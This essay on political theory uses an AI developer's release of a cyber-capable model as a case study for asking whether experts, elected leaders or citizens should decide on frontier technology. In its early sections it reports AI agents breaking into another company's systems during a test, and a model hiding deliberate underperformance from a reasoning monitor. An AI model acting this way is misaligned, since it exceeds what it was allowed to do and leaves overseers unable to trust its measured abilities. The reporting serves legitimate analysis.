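# Expert guardianship or public deliberation: who should decide about frontier technology

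## Who decides about a frontier technology, and what the decision contains

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released an AI model called GPT-6 Astra. Two days earlier, the company had rated it "Critical" for cyber attack in *Path to Astra* (2026). That is the top level on OpenAI's own scale, and none of its earlier models had reached it. OpenAI released Astra with safeguards and limited the fullest cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

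Governments, companies and scientists have faced similar decisions over nuclear weapons, gene splicing and aircraft. These decisions require technical knowledge that few people have, and they also determine what dangers other people will live with. Political theorists give four main answers to who should make them: elected leaders, experts, the public at large, or a group of ordinary citizens chosen by lottery and briefed by experts. Which answer seems best depends largely on what one thinks the decision consists of.

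### What OpenAI decided

OpenAI is a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models. It grades the dangers of its models under its own rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biology and chemistry, cyber attack, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. In each area a model can reach a High or a Critical threshold. A model reaches Critical for cyber attack if, without human help, it can find flaws unknown to a program's makers and build working attacks on them across many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if, given only a goal, it can carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

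On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached this level. The company was already dealing with the aftermath of a July incident in which other AI agents of its own had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cyber test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one stage of training for its newest models, and heavy costs and delays from rebuilding its research systems. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

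OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives vetted users access for security work, would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. OpenAI could have kept the model in the laboratory or given it only to vetted defenders. It therefore decided both whether to release the model and who would get which abilities, in what order, and behind which filters.

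### Questions of fact and questions of value

Evidence can, at least in principle, settle a question of fact even between people who want different things, but people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree on a question of value. The Astra decision contained at least five questions, most of which involved both fact and value.

The model's capabilities are the part of the decision closest to pure fact. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and asked it to break in; they could supervise but not help. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the commercial product's protections, and after another 12 hours it had one on the official release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the model, also contains a less alarming result. Irregular, a security firm, tested Astra as a third-party evaluator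 (an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims). Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These results do not quite contradict each other, because the targets differed and the definition of Critical leaves open how many systems are "many" and how much protection makes one "hardened". Somebody still had to judge whether the evidence justified a Critical rating, and that judgment depends partly on values. Too high a rating delays tools that defenders want and costs the company money, while too low a rating could put a weapon in the hands of strangers. Browser tests cannot settle which error is worse, and OpenAI took the cautious reading.

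How well the safeguards hold is also a factual question, but the evidence is thinner. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of harmful cyber requests that attackers had disguised to get past it, while Sol had refused 59%. OpenAI relies on further layers of filters to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. Four outside firms tried to get around the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI still expects that some all-purpose method of getting around the safeguards exists for any model built like today's.

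The company is less sure that it could catch Astra itself misbehaving. Its monitors read the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only this reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the spoiled answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Although Astra was following instructions, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that underperformed in earnest. If a model can hide its knowledge, every measurement of its abilities is less reliable. The specialists know more about this than anyone else does, but they recognize that there is much they cannot yet measure.

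The decision also involves judging how much risk is worth how much benefit. Under OpenAI's rulebook, a model may be released once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Engineers can estimate how much a safeguard reduces a risk, but they have no special standing to decide how much reduction is sufficient. Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone agreed a release would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that killed 5,000 people. That is an average of half a death a year, and if the same model helped hospitals fend off a few ordinary attacks, it might well save more lives than that. Someone who simply adds up expected harms would release it. Someone else who accepts the same numbers might oppose the release because they believe that a small chance of catastrophe should count for more than its expected deaths, or that a company may not impose such a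 risk on strangers for profit.

The benefits are real, and they come from the same ability as the danger. Defenders build trial attacks to find out which flaws in their software matter most. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under ordinary safeguards and 92% with the special access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. Safeguards that stop attackers therefore also stop much defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relayed the company's warning that they might also halt legitimate work unrelated to security. How much of this to accept again depends on what one values.

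Some of the value judgements in OpenAI's rulebook look like technical definitions. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that closed several hospitals and killed forty patients would fall below this threshold. OpenAI says that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms, but deciding where the strictest procedure begins is still a judgement about what matters most. The rulebook also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly admit the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Whether a competitor's recklessness entitles a company to relax its own requirements is a fairly hard moral question.

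Who bears the risk is partly a factual question and partly a question of what those people are owed. The scenarios that OpenAI planned against include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the international financial system with losses in the billions. Security specialists and economists can work out who would be hit in each case. Many of the victims, such as a bank's customers or the residents of a town downstream of a water plant, would never have used Astra. The early benefits go to vetted organisations, subscribers and OpenAI. Experts can describe how the risks and benefits are distributed, but that does not settle whether the people who bear the risks have a claim to compensation, a warning or a vote.

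The remaining question is who may refuse. A customer who distrusts Astra can choose not to use it, but the town doesn't have that option. Who should hold a veto is entirely a question of value, and expertise in computer security doesn't help answer it, although who holds one now has a straightforward factual answer.

### Who made the Astra decision

OpenAI's leadership, meaning chief executive Sam Altman or a person he designates, made the decision to release Astra. It determined that the safeguards were sufficient after the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, made a recommendation based on a confidential report. Under the 2025 rulebook, the leadership appoints the panel's members and chair, accepts any remaining risk, and may decide without the panel. The board of directors may reverse the decision. Outside testers included Irregular and the UK's AI Security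 Institute, a government body that studied how easily Astra might evade monitoring, in what it called a limited amount of time. OpenAI's account of the decision mentions no public hearing, vote or regulator's approval, and no power for any tester to stop the release. Neither the makers of the software that Astra can break into nor the people who depend on that software had a say. They could read a summary of the confidential report on the day the model came out. OpenAI said it withheld the rest because some of the details might help attackers.

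The arrangement did produce restraint. OpenAI delayed its own product in August, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) confirms that it has since held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. But only the company's own officers could order this restraint, and they were also hearing complaints from users about the staged rollout, as TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported. Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. People who might have preferred no release at all had no comparable way to influence the company. OpenAI has accepted that its own judgement is not enough to decide whether to proceed with AI that improves itself without human involvement. In a post quoted in BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it wrote that this decision must depend partly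 on "informed democratic choices", but it set no such condition for Astra.

### Guardians, delegates and citizens

Several arrangements could replace this one, and they have established names.

Guardianship is rule by a minority who hold authority because of their knowledge and virtue, and whose authority the public cannot revoke. A permanent council of AI scientists with the final say on every release would be a guardianship, even if its members were wise.

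Delegation means that a public or a legislature gives experts or officials authority that it can withdraw. An aviation regulator may know far more than the parliament that set it up, but the parliament can overrule, reform or abolish it.

Democratic elitism is the view that citizens should choose between competing leaders at elections and leave policy to the winners. On this view, the Astra decision would belong to an elected government or its appointees, and citizens who disliked the result could vote the government out.

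Participatory democracy is the view that people should take part directly in decisions that affect them, beyond voting for representatives. Residents of the town by the water plant would have a say before the release, and in some versions a vote.

A deliberative mini-public is a small group of citizens, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who study a question, discuss it and give a judgement. A large one is called a citizens' assembly. The lottery is known as sortition, and organisers usually adjust it to match the population on traits such as age and education.

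Of these, guardianship and delegation are the easiest to confuse, because under both the same experts can make the same day-to-day decisions while everyone else defers. A patient defers to her surgeon on nearly everything technical, but she keeps her authority because she can ask for a second opinion, refuse the operation or change doctors. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued against guardianship, emphasized this difference between deferring to experts and surrendering authority to them. Good reasons for relying on experts are therefore not enough to justify letting them rule.

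The right to change doctors is useful only if the patient can tell that the treatment is going badly, has another doctor to go to, and has time to switch. OpenAI's position over Astra doesn't fit this comparison neatly, because the public never delegated the decision to the company, which acted as the product's owner. But a legislature could still take such decisions away from OpenAI, which it could not do to true guardians, so the company's position looks closer to delegation than to guardianship. Time is the hardest of the three conditions to meet, because OpenAI reserves its strictest procedure for dangers whose harm would be immediate or irreparable. If the public can dismiss its experts only after such harm, it has about as much control over that decision as it would under guardians.

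## Schumpeter's case for leaving policy to elected elites

The right to dismiss an expert is of little use to people who cannot tell good treatment from bad. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, the economist Joseph Schumpeter (1943) argued that citizens are in roughly that position on most national questions, and that democracy should not depend on their judgement of policy. Schumpeter was an Austrian who served as his country's finance minister for little more than half a year in 1919 and later taught at Harvard. His book, first published in the United States in 1942, is the usual source for democratic elitism.

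Schumpeter criticised what he called the classical doctrine of democracy in a chapter of that name. According to the doctrine, there is a common good that any reasonable person can recognise, and the people have a will to pursue it and elect representatives to carry out that will. The doctrine leaves technical work to specialists, who serve the people's will as a doctor serves a patient's wish to get well. In *Joseph A. Schumpeter and The Theory of Democracy*, Elliott (1994) names Rousseau, Bentham and the two Mills as the thinkers Schumpeter had in mind.

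### From the common good to the competition for votes

The argument takes up chapters 21 and 22 of the book and has five steps.

1. There is no single common good. People want different things from society, and no reasoning can remove the difference, because ultimate values lie outside logic. Schumpeter's example was the split between Americans who wanted their country to arm and fight for the right all over the world and Americans who wanted it to work out its own problems. A compromise, he thought, would only spoil both ideals.

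2. Agreement on ends would not settle particular issues. Everybody may want health and still disagree about vaccination. Even if everyone wanted the greatest possible economic satisfaction, they would still differ over how much of it to give up now for the sake of later.

3. A citizen's sense of reality and responsibility fades with distance from daily life. People have fairly definite wishes about their families, trades and townships, because they see what their choices lead to and have to live with it. They cope tolerably with local affairs. They also respond promptly to national measures that put money in their pockets, though in a selfish and short-sighted way. On remote national and international questions their opinions have no consequences that they can notice, and they put less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge.

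4. Organised groups manufacture much of the popular will. Parties, business interests and idealists can shape what inattentive citizens want, and they use the methods of advertisers. A smoker eventually notices a bad cigarette, however pretty the girl on the poster. Voters often have no such check, because they cannot try out a momentous policy cheaply and its effects are hard to read.

5. Democracy is therefore a competition between leaders. If the people have no ready-made will for their representatives to carry out, their role is to produce a government, and the government decides the issues. Schumpeter defined democracy as the arrangement in which individuals gain the power to decide "by means of a competitive struggle for the people's vote".

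Schumpeter's claims about the common good fit the Astra decision rather well, but they give no reason to prefer a politician's answer. If there is no correct answer about how much risk is acceptable, neither a minister nor a scientist can find one, and a referendum could settle the matter just as a cabinet meeting could.

Schumpeter had one argument for leaving even questions of value to leaders. In 1801 and 1802, Napoleon settled the quarrel between the French state and the Catholic church on terms that proved widely popular. Schumpeter argued that none of the hostile camps could have offered those terms, but all of them could accept them once somebody imposed them. He may well be right about France. But Napoleon faced no competitive election, and Schumpeter himself described Napoleon's rule as a military dictatorship. The example therefore supports dictatorship at least as much as it supports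 elected leaders, and other dictators have imposed settlements that were disasters.

Schumpeter's case therefore depends mostly on his claims about how citizens think, and his evidence for them is weaker than his confident tone suggests. He drew on Gustave Le Bon's psychology of crowds, which he admitted had a narrow factual basis, on what economists had learned about advertising, and on his own observation of political life. These chapters report no surveys or experiments.

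### Why a sensible person might stay ignorant

The American journalist Walter Lippmann had made a related case in *The Phantom Public* in 1925. He argued that the average voter is incapable of governing and that the public politicians appeal to is a phantom. He compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row, who knows that the events on stage affect him but cannot keep his mind on them. In his account, a few people in any one affair are agents, who know the business and act in it, and everyone else is a bystander. The same person moves between these roles. A hospital's network engineer is an agent when the hospital's systems need repair, but a bystander when OpenAI sets its release policy.

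Lippmann left the bystanders one task, which was to step in when the agents could not settle a crisis among themselves. Schumpeter allowed them even less, and thought that sudden public revolts against a minister between elections went against the spirit of the democratic method. (The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann that better communication could turn scattered bystanders into a real public.)

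The economist Anthony Downs later gave a simpler explanation of the citizen's ignorance in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Learning about policy takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election, so a sensible person may choose not to learn. Economists call this rational ignorance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a voter needs ten hours to study two candidates' policies on the release of AI models. She values her time at $20 an hour, so studying costs her $200. The better policy is worth $1,000 more to her than the worse one, and studying would switch her vote to the candidate who supports it. If her chance of casting the deciding vote is one in a million, her expected gain from studying is $1,000 divided by a million, or a tenth of a cent. She would benefit more from spending the ten hours choosing a car, because her choice determines which car she gets.

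The calculation changes if the voter cares about other people. If the better policy is worth $1,000 to each of 100 million citizens, it is worth $100 billion in total, and a one-in-a-million chance of bringing it about is worth $100,000. She therefore has some reason to study the issue, although the candidate she votes for will have positions on many other matters and might drop this one after the election. Rational ignorance describes the incentive of someone who thinks mostly of her own household. That probably describes many voters on many issues, but it need not apply to everyone.

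Downs and Schumpeter both expect voters to be ignorant, but for different reasons. Schumpeter thought that people reason worse when they turn to politics. In Downs's theory, they reason well and conclude that becoming informed isn't worth the effort.

The main reply to both of them is that ignorance in a mass election does not show that people are incapable of judging when their judgement counts. The same voter, with no more ability than before, would have a reason to study if she sat on a committee of thirteen that chose the policy by majority. Suppose that each of the other twelve is equally likely to vote either way. They will split six to six about 23% of the time, so ten hours of study, which still costs her $200, is now worth about $226 to her.

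Schumpeter's own examples support the reply. He observed that a lawyer reads a brief with trained attention but accepts political claims in the newspaper that he would refute in court. People think clearly when they play bridge because they have a definite task and fixed rules, and because everyone can see at once when a mistake is made and who made it. Schumpeter explained the citizen's ignorance by the absence of these conditions, so one would expect it to shrink where they are present.

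Schumpeter doubted that citizens could be taught to judge policy well, because he thought lectures, classes and discussion groups had achieved very little. "People cannot be carried up the ladder," he wrote. But people who attend a lecture on foreign policy have no responsibility for deciding it, and by Schumpeter's own account, information without responsibility should fail. His evidence therefore doesn't show how citizens would do if they were given both.

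The reply supports small bodies of citizens with real authority more than it supports referendums, because no one can make each vote likely to matter in an electorate of millions. It also doesn't establish that such citizens would judge well, which only experience with them can show.

### What the method needs in order to work

In chapter 23, Schumpeter argued that a large industrial country needed more than competitive elections to be governed well. It also needed able politicians, a limited range of political decisions, a strong bureaucracy, and self-control on all sides.

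He thought the only effective guarantee of able politicians was a social class whose members go into politics as a matter of course, as in England. He considered the ministers and members of parliament of Weimar Germany honest and conscientious but mostly not very able, because abler people had chosen other careers. For a technical decision like the one about Astra, able politicians would be those who can choose good advisers and notice when the advisers disagree, even if they could never follow the browser attack themselves. Few people today would accept a governing class in order to get such politicians.

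The condition most relevant to technology is the limit on what politics decides. Schumpeter used the example of a criminal code. He argued that parliament should decide whether the country is to have one, and perhaps settle a few disputed points, such as whether certain practices of trade unions or employers are crimes. On everything else it should accept specialists' advice whatever its members think, because popular slogans about crime are almost always wrong and laymen swing between vindictiveness and sentimentality.

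A parliament that followed this model would decide whether a company needs a licence to release an AI model that can attack computer networks. It might also decide whether the general public may have such abilities at all, but it would leave the tests and thresholds to specialists. But Schumpeter let the government pick out the disputed points, and a government could easily mistake OpenAI's definition of severe harm for a drafting detail and leave it to the specialists.

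Schumpeter argued that politics could be limited without shrinking the state. He pointed to judges, the Interstate Commerce Commission in the United States, and the Bank of England before 1914, all of which exercised public functions at some distance from party politics. He warned that ministers can corrupt such bodies merely by using their power of appointment ruthlessly.

Schumpeter thought the bureaucracy had to be well trained, proud of its traditions, and strong enough to guide ministers and, if need be, instruct them. For that, its members must largely decide among themselves who gets hired and promoted. Government AI testers with this standing could tell a minister that a company's safety report was wrong, and keep their jobs even if the minister disliked hearing it. But Schumpeter also said that a country cannot create such a service quickly or buy one, which is a problem when the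 technology changes from month to month.

Schumpeter expected self-control from everyone. Voters and parliaments must resist crooks and cranks, the opposition must not undermine the government at every opportunity, and people must tolerate attacks on their most cherished ideals. Voters must also accept that once they have elected someone, political action is the representative's business, not theirs. Schumpeter thought they should not instruct their representatives or even bombard them with letters and telegrams. A mass email campaign against the release of an AI model would presumably break the same rule.

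This is the hardest of his demands to accept, and it fits poorly with his claim a chapter earlier that genuine wishes, such as the wish of the unemployed for benefits, can lie dormant for decades until some leader takes them up. A leader whose constituents never write to him is less likely to discover what they want. Staying silent also hurts some people more than others. A company with a model to release can usually get a meeting with a minister, while the residents of a town downstream of a vulnerable water plant may have few ways to be heard except letters.

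### A low opinion of elites

Schumpeter counted removing a government as part of the electorate's function of producing one, so leaders in his scheme remain answerable to voters. Voters normally control them only by refusing to re-elect them, which Elliott calls a limited but significant control. Schumpeter also thought that open competition for office would, in most cases, bring considerable freedom of discussion and of the press.

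Schumpeter did not want to give more power to the educated either. He wrote that citizens' ignorance and poor judgement were, if anything, more shocking among the educated and those who had succeeded outside politics than among the uneducated. This counts against epistocracy, at least in the form of extra votes for graduates. It also means that building a successful AI company is no evidence of good judgement about which dangers a society should accept.

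Schumpeter did not think much better of elected politicians. He compared a prime minister to a horseman so busy staying in the saddle that he cannot plan his ride. He argued that competing for votes forces leaders to think short-term and makes it very hard for them to serve the nation's long-term interests. He suggested that the British government of 1914 may have been so absorbed in its political game that it noticed the danger of war too late. That example challenges the case for relying on elected leaders to guard against rare catastrophes from new technology, and it comes from the country whose politicians he admired most.

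The political theorist Natasha Piano, in *What is "Schumpeterianism" anyway?*, draws on such passages to argue that both Schumpeter's followers and his critics have misread him. She finds him more scornful of elites than of the masses across the book. He thought intellectuals lacked practical knowledge and bore no responsibility for the results of their ideas. He described French parliamentary politics as a parlour game and credited French workers with seeing through their politicians' phrases. He also called Bismarck's attempt to crush German socialism by force a fatal mistake. Piano concludes that he offered competition for leadership as an honest description of what modern states call democracy, not as an ideal.

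The evidence of Schumpeter's contempt for elites is hard to dispute, although Piano sometimes hardens his words. He wrote that success at the polls "may" work against people who would govern well, but she has him saying that it does. The claim that he was only describing, not prescribing, is weaker. Chapter 23 is full of requirements, and the one that voters leave their representatives alone is hardly neutral description. Medearis (1997), in *Schumpeter, the New Deal, and Democracy*, also finds that he saw a tendency towards democratic control of the workplace in 1930s America and deplored it. Schumpeter most likely distrusted nearly everyone and thought that electoral competition at least made it possible to remove the people in charge.

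Piano has since gone further than he did. In *What Is Democracy Beyond Elections* (2025), an excerpt from her book *Democratic Elitism*, she argues that it may be time to stop equating democracy with elections, because elections tend to favour the rich and have lost their democratic credibility as a result.

### Elites whom no voter can remove

Voters cannot remove the OpenAI executives who released Astra or the safety panel that advised them. Schumpeter discussed a similar political system, a constitutional monarchy in which the monarch can appoint and dismiss ministers. OpenAI's safety staff have roughly the same relationship to its chief executive as those ministers had to their monarch. Schumpeter declined to call such a monarchy democratic, even if the people were content with it and voted against every proposal to change it, because it gave them no way to put somebody else in charge.

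A defender of OpenAI could cite the Bank of England, which before 1914 was legally just a business corporation but had a public role and its own policy. Schumpeter cited that independence with approval. But he assumed that a government grants such a body its powers and keeps general supervision over it, and no government granted OpenAI its power over Astra.

Schumpeter believed that market competition forces incompetent manufacturers to improve or drives them out of business. But the customers who complained about Astra's staged release wanted wider access, and people who never used the model cannot put pressure on its developer by cancelling a subscription.

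The safety staff have a direct responsibility that ordinary citizens lack, which might be a reason to trust them. That trust is reasonable for much of their testing, since an attack on a browser either works or fails and the testers soon know which. A decision to release a model gives less immediate feedback than a game of bridge. The harm from a mistake may appear months later, through an attacker whose tools nobody can trace, and the staff may never learn that they were wrong.

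Schumpeter's defence of elites would therefore apply to the Astra decision only if elected officials controlled it. They would need the legal power to refuse a release and a civil service able to check the company's claims independently. Voters could then remove a government that allowed the release of a dangerous model.

Schumpeter's own account of voters suggests that their control over elected officials might be loose. The release of an AI model seems remote to most people until an attack reaches their bank or hospital, and at an election it competes with taxes, prices and other issues. The companies can also afford to advertise. Schumpeter noted that private interests often use their resources to interfere with the competition for leadership, so an official with the power to stop a release might rely on the firm that wants to make it to fund the next campaign.

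## The case for rule by experts, and Dahl's reply

An official who needs an AI company's money for the next campaign is a poor judge of that company's models. One remedy is to give decisions about the technology permanently to experts who don't have to win elections. Plato made the first famous case for this kind of guardianship in the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC.

### Plato's navigator

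Plato compared the city to a ship. The owner, who stands for the people, is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of the sea. The sailors, who stand for politicians, fight over the helm, although none of them has learned to steer and they deny that anyone can teach it. They beg the owner for control, or drug him, and they admire whoever helps them get it. One man has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds, but the sailors dismiss him as a useless stargazer. He stands for the philosopher, who Plato thought should be in charge.

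The argument compares governing to skills such as medicine. Sick people want a doctor who knows medicine, and they don't choose one by asking their neighbours to vote. Plato thought that governing is also a skill, and a harder one, so leaving it to untrained people is a mistake, like letting sailors who never learned navigation steer a ship.

The usual objection to rule by experts is that a navigator knows how to reach a harbour, but the passengers decide which harbour they want. Plato thought that long study could teach rulers what is good as well as how to achieve it. His rulers would train until the age of fifty, and they would own no private property so that they had little to gain from office. Few people today believe in a science of the good, and modern defenders of expert rule have mostly tried to make their case without relying on one.

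### Rule by expert institutions

In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, the philosopher Anne Jeffrey defends a limited epistocracy in which experts rule only within their own field, such as public health or climate science. She would give this power to institutions because problems like climate change are too complex for any single expert to grasp.

She calls a suitable body a "specialized institution" and sets three conditions for it. First, it must have the best available knowledge of a subject that is not mainly political, and outsiders must be unable to work that knowledge out themselves, even with the research and plenty of time. Second, its knowledge must give people good reason to believe what it tells them on some matter of practical importance. Third, it must be able to issue orders that bind citizens, enforced by police and courts. The UK's AI Security Institute, which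 helped to test Astra, might come to meet the first two conditions, but it had no power to stop the release.

If elected officials grant experts their power and can take it back, Jeffrey regards the arrangement as democracy with expert help. The orders of a true specialized institution would be binding even if elected officials never approved them. Her proposal is therefore guardianship within a field, although she doesn't use that word.

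She claims that such bodies would easily outperform both pure democracy and a system in which elected officials take expert advice but make the final decisions. Her reasons are that these bodies pool the knowledge of many specialists, have established procedures for acting quickly in an emergency, and do not have to please lobbyists or voters. Her main example is Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when critics blamed the slow federal response partly on the inexperience of the man President Bush had appointed to run FEMA, the disaster agency. She imagines merging FEMA with the National Weather Service, so that a forecast would activate emergency powers without waiting for a president or a governor.

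This is thin evidence for such a large claim. Katrina shows that an unqualified director can do great damage, but a legislature can address that problem without giving up its authority. In 2006 Congress required FEMA's head to have emergency management experience, and the president still makes the appointment.

Jeffrey's best candidate for an existing specialized institution is the World Trade Organization, which ruled on a European Union ban on seal products. But the European Parliament and the member governments had passed that ban, and the WTO's judges accepted its basic aim because of the public's moral concern about seals, which is not a matter of trade expertise. Jeffrey allows that there may be no real examples yet. If so, nobody has been able to compare the results of such institutions with those of democracies.

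She takes more seriously the worry that citizens would have nothing left to say. If a body both knows best and has the power to command, citizens cannot rationally disbelieve it or legally disobey it. Health experts drew up the government's response to Liberia's Ebola epidemic of 2014, but their measures were less effective because some people refused to give up burial customs that spread the virus. The experts were right about the virus, but they had assumed that everyone put physical health before religious ritual.

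Jeffrey therefore wants specialized institutions to offer citizens several permitted options. An order would take the form "if you value this, do A; if you value that, do B", and people must be able to take either option without giving up their reasonable basic commitments. "Evacuate, or stay and pay a fine" would fail this test, because a poor religious minority might be unable to do either. A limit on each person's carbon emissions could pass, since people could choose how to meet it and suggest new ways to do so.

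This seems a sensible rule for duties that people carry out individually. An expert body could tell hospitals to either install a security update within a week or disconnect the affected machines. The rule doesn't help much with the release of a model like Astra, because everyone has to live with the same release. Residents of the town downstream of the water plant can't choose the option in which strangers don't have the model.

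### The right to competent decisions

Jason Brennan, an American political philosopher, starts from what governments owe the people they coerce. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he considers a jury that ignores the evidence and finds a defendant guilty on a whim. Most people would say the state has no right to enforce the verdict, even if the defendant happens to be guilty.

Brennan's competence principle extends this judgement to politics. He argues that it is presumably unjust to take away people's lives, liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, through a decision made by an incompetent body, or one made incompetently or in bad faith. He thinks many electorates resemble the bad jury, and the people they outvote cannot escape the results. One of his proposed remedies, which Jeffrey also mentions, keeps universal suffrage but gives a body of knowledgeable people the power to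 veto laws, though not to make them.

The principle is attractive, but it applies to experts too. OpenAI's tests suggested that the company probably could not reliably detect a model hiding its abilities. A council of scientists relying on the same tests might not be competent to approve a release either. A veto over laws also would not have stopped Astra, because OpenAI did not need a law to release it.

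### Speed, secrecy and catastrophe

There are also practical arguments for guardianship, and the clearest examples involve nuclear weapons. A president told that missiles are on their way has minutes to respond. *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), an essay by the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon, describes any authorised use of nuclear weapons as essentially an authoritarian decision, even in a democracy, because very few people deliberate and one person decides.

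Secrecy further limits who can take part in these decisions. A government cannot publish the design of a warhead for public comment, and OpenAI withheld parts of its safety report on Astra because those parts might help attackers. Democracies also rely on noticing and correcting their mistakes, which they cannot do if the first mistake destroys the country.

Robert Dahl once found much of this persuasive. Krepon quotes a 1953 essay in which Dahl wrote that secrecy had put decisions of enormous consequence into the hands of a few people. He added that atomic energy belonged to "a growing class of situations" for which traditional democratic processes were rather unsuitable.

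These arguments justify less than guardianship. A fire chief gives orders at a fire without consulting anyone, but the town council can still write the building code and replace the chief. Similarly, the need to decide quickly about a launch doesn't settle who should decide, in the years beforehand, which missiles to build or when to use them. OpenAI didn't have to decide about Astra within minutes either, since 27 days passed between its August warning and the release.

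Secrecy is a reason to show the details only to people with clearance, who can include elected representatives. Guardians could also make an irreversible mistake. That danger supports rule by guardians only if they are less likely to make one than a government that voters can remove, a claim Dahl later attacked.

### What a guardian would need

Dahl published *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* in 1985. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985) is an extract from the book that he gave as a lecture in Santiago, Chile, which was then under military rule. He chose nuclear weapons because they suit the case for guardianship so well. Few subjects are as complex, and none could affect more people. He argued that a guardian would need moral understanding of the public good, instrumental knowledge of how the world works and what each policy would do, and virtue, meaning the ability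 and will to pursue the public good.

Dahl started with moral understanding. May a country threaten a nuclear war to prevent one? If Soviet missiles were already in the air, would firing back achieve anything except revenge? At what point would surrender be better than fighting on? Knowing how to build or aim a missile doesn't help anyone answer these questions, and nobody has given a reason to think that weapons experts judge them better than other people do. Dahl suspected that such work might even dull the moral sense. He quoted Paul Bracken, a scholar of nuclear command, who reported that strategists, like their critics, often found it insane to ask how the weapons would actually be used. This is one scholar's impression, but the main point doesn't depend on it.

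A defender of guardianship could promise to train the experts in ethics as well. Dahl replied that instrumental knowledge would still be a problem. Specialists know a great deal about one thing, but most policies involve several, and no single science covers them all. He proposed testing anyone who claims to have such a science by having them explain their policies in a dozen areas to experts in each.

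Dahl also thought that experts' advice often rests on assumptions about how the world behaves that are not scientific. His main example was the American decision to put several warheads on each missile and aim each warhead at a different target. Critics relying on little more than common sense warned that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did. This made arms control harder, and by the time Dahl was writing, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to smaller missiles with one warhead each.

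The example shows that specialists can miss something that outsiders see. But American weapons planners worked under elected presidents, who could have refused the new missiles, so democratic control failed too. In another of Dahl's examples, the official who looked after the briefcase with the nuclear launch messages said that no president in his time had kept up with its contents or could have opened it. That sounds at least as much like a failure of presidents as of experts.

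Dahl's most original argument concerns risk. Suppose that an unusual flu will kill 600 people unless the government adopts one of two programmes. The first will save 200 people. The second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Each saves 200 people on average, so we can't choose between them by comparing averages.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who devised the problem, found that 72% of people chose the first programme. They then described the same options to another group in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second. Dahl emphasised that the wording swayed sophisticated respondents as often as it did naive ones.

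A well-run expert body could avoid this error by always looking at both wordings. It would still have to choose between a certain rescue and a gamble, and its members couldn't work out from their knowledge of influenza how much of a gamble to take with other people's lives.

Dahl then posed a harder choice between two nuclear strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing war indefinitely, but if war comes, it will kill virtually every American. The second is less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill about a quarter of them. If the chance of war were 5% under the first and 20% under the second (these figures are invented), the expected deaths would be equal. In reality, nobody knows the chances except within a very wide range. Experts might usefully narrow that range, but they couldn't tell the public whether to prefer a smaller chance of extinction or a larger chance of a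 lesser disaster.

The remaining requirement is that guardians be virtuous. Dahl objected that guardians hold their power permanently, so the people could recover it only by revolution. He cited Lord Acton's saying that power tends to corrupt, and John Stuart Mill's view that people's interests are safe only when they can defend them themselves. He observed that subordinates in twentieth-century authoritarian regimes distorted the information they passed up, and that nobody could check the rulers' eccentricities. He also thought no one had found a satisfactory way to choose and train guardians, or to remove bad ones.

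The generals and party leaders who ran those regimes were not much like the scientists Jeffrey has in mind, and a narrow expert body would have fewer opportunities for abuse. But if the members of an AI council began to approve their friends' models, someone would still need the power to dismiss them, and whoever had that power would hold the final authority.

Dahl also argued that people who govern themselves learn from their mistakes and become more responsible, while guardianship would stunt them. This may be true of taxes or schools, but the argument is weak for nuclear weapons, the subject he had chosen, because few people would survive a nuclear war to learn from it. His better argument is that a bad democracy is a misfortune but a bad dictatorship is an abomination, so a cautious person should choose democracy. To address the public's lack of knowledge, he proposed a panel of randomly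 chosen citizens.

### Knowing better and being in charge

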